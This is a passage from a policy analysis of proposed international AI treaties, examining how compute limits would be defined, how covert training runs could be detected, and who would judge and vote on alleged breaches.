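Counting operations requires rules, because chips can perform them at different levels of numerical precision and two honest engineers might convert them into different totals. MIRI's draft uses either the raw count or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. It also counts large searches for good training settings if they change the model. The monopoly proposals have no such definitions.

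It can also be uncertain how much compute a developer used. Epoch AI could only estimate that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, partly from comments about the model's cost. Under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that estimate would not show whether Anthropic had broken the rule. The company's own records might, but a tribunal would need some way to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing laws rely on figures that developers report themselves.

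Compute, even when counted correctly, can also be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A compute limit might therefore forbid a large, mediocre model while allowing a smaller, more dangerous one.

CIGI's risk tiers avoid this mismatch but require a judgement in every difficult case. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance that Country X's system causes a catastrophe at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious estimate in a "reasonable range". X would dispute whether one in 100 is reasonable, and the paper doesn't attach a probability to any tier. X could also fairly object that it couldn't have known its system's tier before starting development. The commission could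 warn developers by publishing a list of system types and their tiers. If it defined those types by training compute, much of the scheme would work like a compute limit with a better procedure for updating it.

Forethought's draft combines the two kinds of rule. Members would need approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and they could not get it if the model could "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Compute can be counted, but the draft has no test for whether automation is meaningful, such as when a model writes all of a laboratory's code but chooses none of its experiments. Because approval comes before training, the project would have to predict the model's abilities and keep checking them during training. A developer that skipped approval would be easier to judge, because it would be in breach whatever its model could do.

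### Assuming the worst about purpose

MIRI's draft bans any attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Proving an attempt would normally require proving what the developers intended. The same problem led the American planners of 1946 to give up on inspecting national atomic plants.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, if a developer exceeds the training limits without explicit authorisation, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The version on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same clause. An accuser would have to prove that the run exceeded a limit and that nobody authorised it, but would not have to prove the developer's aim.

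Suppose a group of hospitals trains a diagnostic model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without asking for permission. The hospitals could have applied for an exemption under the draft, which lists medical technology as an example. Because they didn't, the treaty would treat them as trying to build a machine capable of killing everyone. The clause has no provision for them to prove otherwise. A tribunal might read the clause as final, making their real purpose irrelevant to the finding, or it might let them prove their innocence, perhaps by opening their code and data to inspectors.

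A milder presumption is already in force in the EU's AI Act, which treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the usual result is extra duties rather than a ban. *Taking control* puts a different burden of proof on developers, who must show that a system is safe before they may build it. That requirement doesn't settle what an accuser must prove if a developer builds a system without showing that it is safe.

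There is a reasonable case for MIRI's presumption, since nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, and a government that waited for proof of intent might wait too long. But a treaty could get most of the benefit by making unauthorised training above the limit an offence in itself, as Baruch proposed for unlicensed atomic projects. The hospitals would then be guilty only of training without permission, and a tribunal could consider their purpose when deciding how serious the breach was. The distinction matters because the draft lets members go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that is heading for superintelligence.

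The presumption would also not help prove that a run took place. MIRI's draft helps more by requiring monitoring wherever an owner has more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. An undeclared cluster is then a violation whatever its chips are doing, much like the unauthorised uranium mine of 1946. *A Narrow Path* has a looser rule, which bans clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed. Satellites become reliable at detecting clusters at roughly that size. If Country X had accepted either rule, inspectors could act on its data centre without first working out what it had trained.

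## How would unauthorised development be detected, and how strong would the evidence be?

Country X has accepted neither rule, so its accusers would have to show that its data centre carried out a training run above the limit. They would have to build their case from sales records, satellite images, electricity use and what people say, and most of this evidence would also fit a lawful data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, treats a trusted system for such checks as not yet developed.

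Three studies assess the methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates how soon governments could use each one. A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, which assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for combinations of methods that would still work if one method failed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) surveys 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, many of which would also help to find a secret training project.

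| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent explanation that remains | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registries | Who bought AI chips and where they should be | Resale, scrapping, bad records, lawful use | High, under a year |
| Satellite images | A building with a data centre's cooling and power supply | Ordinary cloud or AI services | High, under a year |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Cryptocurrency mining, factories, big hospitals | Depends on the power company's cooperation |
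| Cloud-provider reports | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | AI services, or training below the limit | Records exist; telling workloads apart needs research |
| Inspections | Which chips are on site and, with deep access, what they ran | Poor record-keeping | Counting chips is possible now; checking their use needs research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the work was for and who ordered it | A mistake, a grudge or a lie | High, under a year |
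| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | Any of the above | In use now, but hard for others to check |

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to work other than AI, and a developer can spread a training run over many sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on chip tracking for the same reason.

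Tracking should work well for new chips, but millions already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are in China, without a named owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is their rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size could still reach Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month if each chip matched an H100.

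A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI maps large AI data centres from satellite images and building permits, and by November 2025 its map covered about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that even in the United States, some states and localities don't publish all their construction records. Governments could locate a much larger share by demanding sales records and sending inspectors to count chips.

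The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has come closest to publishing a detection rate. It estimates that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). This assumes that the United States and China agree to jointly control the supply of new chips, trace old ones through the manufacturers' customer records, and let each other's auditors into the data centres. The estimate would not apply to a monopoly that China refused to join.

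The 98.5 per cent figure is the share of chips that could be accounted for with China's help, not the probability of detecting a breach. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, enough to pass 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly 100 days. But the AI Futures Project also calculates that a country training secretly on those chips would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress and a decisive advantage. If so, investigators could have many years to find a hidden project after it broke the treaty and before it became dangerous.

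A sales record might show that X bought 400,000 chips, but not what X did with them. If the chips are missing from their registered address, X may have diverted them to a secret site, or it may have sold them and forgotten to report the sale.

### From a building to a training run

The 10-megawatt figure for what satellites can reliably find comes from a single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

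Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much outsiders can learn about a data centre that isn't hidden. From satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment, Epoch AI estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts of power for its computers, the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, and a capital cost of $9 billion. But it marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". If the user is uncertain even at a well-documented site, analysts studying satellite images of a suspected site will struggle to tell what its chips are computing.

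Electricity use has the same weakness. AI data centres draw a lot of power day and night, which sets them apart from offices but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. X's 400,000 chips would need roughly 400 to 500 megawatts, which is too much for a hospital but could be a very large mine. Power use also can't distinguish training from lawful AI services. Baker and colleagues consider measurements like power draw too coarse to settle any of their main verification questions, though useful as a supplement.

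If the suspect rents its chips, the cloud provider's bill shows the customer, the number of chips and the hours, which together set an upper limit on the FLOP the customer could have used. Investigators can then ask whether the customer's explanation makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. If X or a company loyal to it owns the data centre, however, the only available report comes from the suspect.

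Inspectors could learn much more. They could count the chips and compare the site's power use with what those chips should draw. To find out what the chips had been used for, they could ask X to account for every hour of chip time. They could then check its answer by rerunning a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. X would pass if the unexplained hours were too few for a banned run.

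This would be strong evidence, but much of the method is still experimental. The trusted computers don't exist, and Scher and Thiergart think building them might take years of collaboration. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a working draft of a system that would distinguish training from ordinary use by sampling records the operator had committed to in advance. If inspectors arrived after the run at a site without such equipment, they would have to rely on whatever logs X had kept.

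They would also need permission to enter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. Scher also suggests search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, similar to an idea the UN's atomic commission considered in 1947, but X has accepted no such judge. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusing an inspection an offence in itself, as well as a reason to suspect something worse, but that too would bind only countries that had signed.

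### People who know

An employee can reveal what a training run was for, which satellite images can't show. Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Hiding a site tends to require even more contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

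Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which would matter in a country that imprisons people for leaking. But money and asylum also give informants a reason to exaggerate, so a body judging their claims would want documents or a second witness.

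Interviews can catch people who do not plan to confess, because a group that has agreed on a false story may not tell it consistently. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held in neutral countries, with guarantees of safety. Polygraphs would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable screening tools. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews and whistleblowing would be, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

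Automation will probably weaken whistleblowing and intelligence gathering, which Scher considers the most effective tools against covert projects. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verification, and expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. A covert project would then need chips but only a few trusted people, which would make it easier to staff and make both tools much less useful.

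### What a monopoly does to the evidence

Under a monopoly, proof that a company carried out a huge training run is almost enough to prove a breach. The only lawful explanation is that the project gave permission, and the project would know whether it had. The same proof is weaker evidence under a licensing system, because the company may have a licence. Preparations, such as recruiting specialists in very large training runs, are also more suspicious under a monopoly, because a company has fewer innocent reasons to hire these specialists if nobody outside the project may carry out such runs.

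This advantage begins only at the compute threshold. A lawful run that stopped just short of the threshold would look the same, for most of its length, as one that crossed it. A low limit like MAGIC's would leave far less lawful training that could be confused with unlawful training.

Lawful AI services would be a bigger problem, since none of the monopoly designs bans them in general. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centres for experiments, training and serving customers. X might therefore be able to cite real users.

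Undeclared sites are also harder to assess because analysts have no baseline for them. At a declared site, inspectors would know how many chips to expect and how much power the site normally uses, so they could notice a change. The analysts watching X know that the data centre has run at full power for 90 days, but not whether that is unusual for it.

### How far several weak signals can go

A monitoring system could classify nearly every site correctly and still produce mostly false accusations, because guilty sites would be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 500 large sites is carrying out an unauthorised run. A signal, such as an unusual pattern of power use, has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the guilty site but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones, or about 25 sites.

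The 500 figure is realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The 90 per cent is ambitious, because it is roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for in detecting significant diversions of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), and AI monitoring has no comparable track record. The 5 per cent is an assumption.

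If one of 500 sites is guilty, a signal that flags 90 per cent of guilty sites and 5 per cent of innocent ones would flag, on average, about 25 of the 499 innocent sites. If investigators know nothing else about a flagged site, the probability that it is guilty is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 24.95), or about 3.5 per cent. A second independent signal would wrongly flag one in 20 of those 25 innocent sites, and a third would wrongly flag one in 20 of the innocent sites flagged by both.

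| Signals that all flag the site | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that the guilty site triggers them all | Probability of guilt if signals are independent | Probability of guilt if false alarms overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 90% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Two | 1.2 | 81% | 39% | 14% |
| Three | 0.06 | 73% | 92% | 42% |

Three independent signals are strong evidence of unauthorised development, but a body that required all three would miss the offending site 27 per cent of the time.

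The last column shows what happens when the signals share a cause of error. It assumes that an innocent site that has triggered one signal has a one-in-five chance of triggering the next, instead of one in 20. A lawful AI service could easily trigger both the electricity signal and the satellite signal, because heavy power use produces heat, which requires large cooling equipment. In the extreme case, where the second signal always repeats the first, the probability of guilt stays at 3.5 per cent however many reports the accusers collect.

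Baker and colleagues hope to avoid this with six layers of verification that they describe as largely independent. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The technical layers still need substantial research, so a monopoly that began soon would have to rely on the human ones. The human layers can fail together, because a small, loyal staff could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews and would give an intelligence service fewer people to recruit.

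The example also assumes that one of the 500 sites is guilty, which real investigators wouldn't know. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that one of them was, three independent signals would make a flagged site about 54 per cent likely to be guilty, instead of 92 per cent. A judging body would therefore need to consider how common cheating is as well as how strong the evidence looks. The calculation also doesn't cover a hidden site outside the 500.

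### Evidence that only one government has seen

The best evidence of unauthorised development might come from a spy or an intercepted message. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own efforts. Baker and colleagues expect states to keep doing the spying, because giving an international body its own spies would expose its members to new risks.

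American and Soviet arms control treaties protected each side's satellites and other monitoring equipment from interference, and each government could judge its own evidence. A body that judges on behalf of many countries would have to trust evidence from one of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on the United States and China to check each other, since each has a reason to expose the other. This works less well if both belong to the project and the suspect is a small outsider with no powerful ally to examine the accusation.

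The agency with the evidence would want to show it to as few people as possible, because a detailed report can reveal who supplied it. The agency might give judges a summary, or let a few officials with security clearance read the original. X would probably see neither, so it could not argue that a witness had misunderstood or a document was forged. Neither MAGIC nor CIGI's design specifies who may see such material. In Forethought's vote on X's good standing, some members could have only a summary of the evidence to rely on.

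An accusation that other states cannot check can be wrong. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, citing informants he did not name. The other members could not question the informants, and nobody found such laboratories after the invasion.

AI may make this problem worse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also spread so much disinformation and noise that human sources will become more important. A judging body would then have good reason to doubt an intercepted message or a leaked file and to ask for the person behind it, but human sources are usually what intelligence agencies are least willing to reveal.

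The safest way to use secret intelligence is as a lead. An agency can tell inspectors which building to visit and what to look for, and the judges can base their finding on what the inspectors bring back. X could then see and answer that evidence, and the agency would not have to name its source.

When the results remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps. Investigators would first ask for clarification, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site, and then seek more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, they could demand that the suspect switch off its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that nobody could get away with a large breach by splitting it into many doubtful ones, though penalties imposed before a finding would sometimes punish an innocent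 country. This approach is sensible for a member that has agreed to inspections, but X could ignore the questions and refuse every visit.

In that case the judges would have a claim they couldn't test. They could treat it as one more signal, but without knowing how often this agency's sources are wrong, they couldn't reliably decide how much weight to give it. Support from a second country's agency would help only if that agency had its own source. If both agencies had relied on the same defector, their reports would count as a single signal.

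## Who would decide that a breach has occurred?

Once investigators have learned what they can about Country X, somebody has to decide whether it committed a breach. The monopoly proposals differ on who that should be, and only CIGI's design includes anything like a judge.

### What the texts provide

Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would judge breaches under MAGIC, so each signatory would presumably decide for itself. Suppose the United States decides that Country Y, a signatory, is letting a cloud company ignore the compute limit, and stops selling chips to Y. The Netherlands, which makes machines that chip factories need, looks at the same evidence, isn't convinced, and continues to treat Y like any other member.

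In much of international law, each government judges for itself whether another has broken a treaty, because there is often no court to go to. Two rivals of similar strength can manage this way for decades, since each can retaliate. But MAGIC needs a single ban that applies everywhere, and it won't have one if each member decides for itself who has broken it.

In *Taking control*, Miotti gives the job to MAGIC itself, which would enforce the compute cap and prevent others from "illegally developing advanced AI", but the paper has no procedure for deciding what is illegal. Its most detailed proposals are for emergencies. A small government team would watch for danger and, if necessary, tell a developer or cloud company to stop a training run. Regulators would rehearse this every few months, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The team would respond to an unacceptable level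 of risk rather than to a breach, so it could stop a lawful run or let an unlawful one continue. That is sensible for a kill switch, but the paper assigns nobody to decide afterwards whether the team was right or whether the developer had broken a rule.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty to go with this scheme. Under it, governments would instead report any "individual or group" they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. Leaders would use a hotline to report suspected non-compliance. The parties would negotiate later about an agency to verify compliance. If two governments disagreed about how the treaty applied, they would have to consult and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so neither could take the other to court without its consent.

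The Security Council can act without the accused government's consent. But it usually decides whether something threatens international peace, not whether a party has kept a treaty, and any of its five permanent members could block action with the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. The duty to report is also narrower than the ban, which begins at 10²⁴ FLOP. It covers only "highly dangerous" systems, a phrase that Miotti doesn't tie to any number.

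CIGI's design is the most complete, with a separate agency, adjudicator and council. In an appendix, Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that the adjudicator would hear disputes between member states and could recommend penalties to the council along with its findings. If X had joined, the agency might report the training run, and the adjudicator might use the scientific commission's risk assessment to decide whether the system belonged in the joint laboratory. The council would decide what penalty to impose, if any.

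Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't prescribe that order, and their list allows another. The agency may recommend enforcement measures directly to member states when it encounters "a given instance of non-compliance". This assumes somebody has already established the non-compliance, most likely the agency itself. Governments could then cut off X's chips on the agency's advice before the adjudicator had heard the case, and the adjudicator might later clear X.

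The council's powers over a finding are also unclear. It might be able to overrule the adjudicator, or it might only be able to decline to punish. If it overruled the finding, X would be innocent. If it declined to punish X, the finding would stand, and other countries could still refuse to trade with X on that basis.

It is also unclear who could start a case. The adjudicator settles disputes between states, so one government could presumably bring a complaint against another. The agency would hold most of the evidence but has no stated right to bring a case. If no government wanted to offend X, the agency's report might never reach the adjudicator.

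The body that judges breaches of a monopoly could also come from an earlier treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global AI project as one way out of a general ban, and assumes that everyone else would remain under the original restrictions. Whoever judged breaches of the ban could continue in that role. That body would at least have existed before the project had interests to protect.

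### Counting the votes in Forethought's plan

In Forethought's plan, the members would decide whether a breach has occurred. Under the draft treaty, their major decisions on good standing and enforcement need two-thirds of the vote. Votes depend on equity. The United States has 52 per cent, the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them, countries in good standing share 10 per cent, and later buyers can acquire the remaining 23 per cent.

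If every share carried a vote, nobody could be found in breach without American agreement, because everyone else holds only 48 per cent. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders hold 15, so the nine founders together have 67 per cent and could pass the finding by a third of a percentage point. If one founder with a 1 per cent share disagreed, the rest would need votes from shareholders who are not founders. The United States could also reach 75 per cent with the later buyers, without the other founders.

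Companies may buy equity in the project, but only countries may vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points that carry votes, or 67.5 per cent. It could then find any country in breach by itself if "two-thirds" means two-thirds of the voting shares. If it means two-thirds of all equity, the United States would still need 14.7 points from the other founders, which hold only 25 between them and could block a finding by voting together.

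The same thing would happen without any companies. Under Forethought's plan, the 23 per cent would be sold in stages, so nobody would own it on the first day. If only voting shares count, the United States would keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one of those 23 percentage points.

It is also uncertain whether the countries sharing the 10 per cent would vote. Votes follow equity, which suggests they would. But the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. Seats on the board of governors go only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. If non-members do vote, X might be able to vote on its own good standing.

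| Countries that can vote | US share of votes | To pass a finding, if only voting shares count | To pass a finding, if all equity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that bought the full 23% | 52% | US plus 14.7 points | US plus 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| Founders and countries that bought the full 23% | 57.8% | US plus 8 points | US plus 14.7 of the other 38 points |
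| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | US alone | US plus 14.7 of the other 25 points |
| Founders only | 77.6% | US alone | US plus 14.7 of the other 15 points |

In the last row, the meaning of "two-thirds" determines whether the United States alone can condemn a country or New Zealand can stop it. New Zealand would need only a little over a third of a percentage point to do so. Forethought doesn't specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 per cent.

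As a safeguard against American control, the article that accompanies the draft treaty also requires two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty omits this requirement. The article gives alignment targets, releases of model weights and deployment as examples of major decisions, but doesn't mention findings of a breach. The author probably meant the safeguard to cover these findings too, but neither text explicitly provides for that.

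Some decisions that determine who is in breach would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone if votes follow the planned shares. The draft lets the project change the compute threshold and doesn't list this as a major decision. The United States could therefore lower the limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP and make a rival's planned run illegal. Approving a run outside the project isn't listed either, so the United States could also make an American company's run legal. Other members could object that changing the threshold amends the treaty, which requires a two-thirds majority, but the draft expressly leaves the number to the project.

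Neither text stops an accused member from voting on its own case. This would rarely matter if the accused were Canada or Japan, but the United States could block any finding against itself, since the other members could not reach two-thirds without it. If it had to abstain and every other share carried a vote, a finding would need 32 of the remaining 48 points, and the other founders would need 17 points beyond their own. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force.

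The draft also doesn't specify what happens if a vote fails. So far, the Country X example has rested on the assumption that X keeps its good standing unless two-thirds of the votes go against it. But the draft defines the major decision as "whether a non-member is in good standing or not", which could equally mean that X needs two-thirds in its favour. X would then lose its good standing if the board deadlocked. A treaty could fix this with one sentence stating the default.

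*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests another way to set the required majority. Its proposed board, which would oversee the safety of the project's own models, might use simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for consequential ones that it may not be able to reverse. By that logic, suspending X's benefits for a month should be easier than Forethought makes it, because members can restore them, whereas a dangerous training run may be impossible to undo. But under Forethought's vote shares, the United States alone would hold a simple majority, so the rule would work only if the votes were distributed differently.

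### What each kind of judge is good for

A political board's great advantage is that its members control the trade, chips and money that a penalty would involve. By the time they find a breach, they have already discussed whether they are willing to act on it. They can also consider consequences that a technical body would ignore, such as whether a finding would drive a wavering country out of the treaty.

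The disadvantage is that they may decide the case on those grounds alone. In November 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to meet its nuclear safeguards obligations over many years. The agency's board of 35 governments did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Britain, France and Germany had been negotiating with Iran in the meantime. South Korea admitted to undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments in 2004, and the board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The South Korean experiments were much smaller, which may have justified the difference, but the board had no published test for non-compliance that outsiders could have applied to both cases.

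Forethought's vote would have the same weakness. A governor who is sure that X trained above the limit might still vote no to avoid a trade war, and one who doubts the evidence might vote yes because X is a military rival. The result would show how the members wanted to treat X, but it may be weak evidence of whether X breached the limit.

A technical agency is better placed to establish the facts. It can follow a site for years and return when something changes, and its inspectors know how a training run differs from a busy AI service. It can also report that it can't verify a country's claims. That is often the accurate finding, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't allow for it. But if the agency both investigates and judges, its inspectors' mistakes may go unnoticed, because the people who collected the evidence also review it.

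Technical bodies also have little power of their own, since they can only recommend. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, gives the example of the UN's civil aviation organisation, whose standards almost every country has adopted. A government that departs from a standard must notify the organisation, and the blog credits this openness with creating a culture of compliance. An AI monopoly couldn't rely on notification alone, because announcing a training run above the limit doesn't make it safer. A duty to notify could still make breaches easier to judge, because if X had to declare every large run, the agency could find it in breach for concealing one without first proving how many FLOP the run had used.

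Courts are better at treating weak and strong countries alike. Both sides can present their case, and the judges have to explain their decision. This is partly why the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, is busy. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) observes that states increasingly turn to the ICJ in conflicts such as those in Gaza and Ukraine, and that compliance with its judgments is under growing pressure.

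The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, in a treaty or otherwise, and X has not. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can appeal to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto any attempt to enforce a judgment against it. In 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

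Courts are also slow, though they can issue interim orders quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen in Arizona. The Court issued an interim order the next day. Arizona executed LaGrand anyway, and the Court gave its final judgment against the United States more than two years later. A court for AI could issue interim orders about as quickly, but a full hearing on a disputed training run would probably last longer than the run.

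An expert panel could answer a narrow question, such as whether X's chips performed more than 10²⁷ operations. Forethought would use a panel if necessary to decide when the project has built AGI, but would leave the project's members to decide whether a breach has occurred. This is odd, because whether a system counts as AGI is a much vaguer question than how large a training run was. The experts would be hard to choose, because the people who best understand frontier training have mostly worked for the companies that the project would hire or shut out. The panel also couldn't settle every issue, since knowledge of AI chips doesn't help anyone decide whether a government is responsible for a private company's data centre.

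A treaty could therefore have experts decide what happened at the site, judges decide whether it broke the treaty and who was responsible, and governments decide what to do about it. CIGI's design is the closest to this, although its commission would assess types of system rather than the facts of a particular case.

The hardest part is limiting what governments can do with a finding they dislike. Under a procedure the World Trade Organization introduced in 1995, a panel, usually of three people, decides whether a member has broken the trade rules. Its report takes effect unless the losing side appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. Since the winner is unlikely to agree, governments can't normally block a report. If Forethought's plan had a similar rule, under which an expert finding stood unless two-thirds of the votes rejected it, the United States could not overturn a finding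 against itself with the 52 per cent of votes it would hold when all the shares carried votes. None of the monopoly proposals contains such a rule.

The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019. A government that lost a case could then leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. An AI treaty would need some way to fill vacancies without the consent of every powerful member.

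### What the texts leave open

None of the proposals has a standard of proof for breaches. CIGI prefers the most cautious estimates of how dangerous a system is, but that wouldn't help in a dispute over whether X had trained a system at all.

The right standard of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that X is guilty, *a* the harm of condemning it wrongly and *b* the harm of clearing it wrongly. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from condemning X and *p* × *b* from clearing it, so condemning it is better when *p* is greater than *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). A governor who thinks that missing a secret AGI project would be nine times as bad as wrongly cutting off a country's trade should condemn X if *p* is above 10 per cent. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should condemn it only if *p* is above 50 per cent.

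In the earlier illustration, a site with three warning signals was 92 per cent likely to be in breach if the signals were independent, but only 42 per cent likely if their false alarms overlapped. The first governor would vote against X in either case, while the second would vote against X only if the signals were independent. Without a common standard, the two governors could agree on every fact and still cast votes that cancel out.

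A very low standard would also condemn many innocent countries. Of those whose probability of guilt was just over 10 per cent, about nine in ten would have done nothing wrong. It makes more sense to raise the standard with the penalty, because a harsher penalty does more harm to an innocent country. A 10 per cent chance of guilt might justify demanding an inspection, but a trade ban should require a much higher probability, and an attack on a data centre should require a higher one still.

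The ICJ has some experience with evidence that lies entirely inside the accused country. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain argued that Albania was responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. The Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where any direct proof would be. But the inferences drawn from that evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. X's accusers would be in a similar position to Britain, and a treaty could let them rely on circumstantial evidence without necessarily requiring that it leave no room for reasonable doubt.

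None of the proposals explicitly gives the accused a right to reply. CIGI's adjudicator would presumably hear both sides of a dispute, but in Forethought's plan X is a non-member and has no seat on the board that would vote on its standing. X might first learn of the accusation when it lost access to the project's models. The treaty could require the board to send X a summary of the case and wait a fixed number of days for an answer. It would also need a rule for cases where X doesn't answer. When a state fails to appear before the ICJ, the judges must still satisfy themselves that the claim against it is well founded. Under a similar rule, the board could count X's refusal to answer as evidence but could not find a breach on that basis alone.

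None of the proposals sets a deadline for deciding whether a breach has occurred. The signatories to Miotti's treaty would meet at least once a year to discuss it, but yearly meetings can't replace a deadline, since the suspected run in X had gone on for only 90 days. Even Intelsat's six-month limit for reviewing a rival satellite system would be too long. A treaty could set a deadline of a few days for an interim decision, such as an order to pause the run, and a later one for the full finding.

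There is no appeal either, nor any procedure for reopening a case. Suppose X loses its good standing and a year later produces reliable logs showing that its run stopped at 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under Forethought's draft, restoring its standing would presumably be another major decision, which the United States could block by itself, as could other members with a little over a third of the votes. Correcting a wrong finding would then be as hard as making it. ICJ judgments are final, but a party can ask the Court to revise one if it discovers a decisive fact that was unknown at the time. X would need at least a similar right to request revision.

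Finally, the judges would not have to publish their reasons. Part of a decision might have to stay secret to protect an intelligence source, but the judges could still publish the rule they applied and the main facts they accepted. Otherwise other governments would know that X had lost but not why. The judges might have decided that a state is responsible for a private company's run, or that two separate runs count towards one total, or only that X had refused to let inspectors in. A government with its own large data centre would need to know which of these was the reason.

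## Can the body that builds the AI judge its rivals fairly?

A right of reply would help Country X only if the judges were willing to rule in its favour, and in a monopoly design they may have good reason to refuse. If the project's own officials hear the case, they are deciding whether to shut down a competitor.

The problem is clearest in Miotti's *Taking control*. Under this proposal, MAGIC would build the most advanced AI, set and revise the limit for everyone else, decide how much risk companies below the limit may take, certify the regulators who review those companies, and act against violators.

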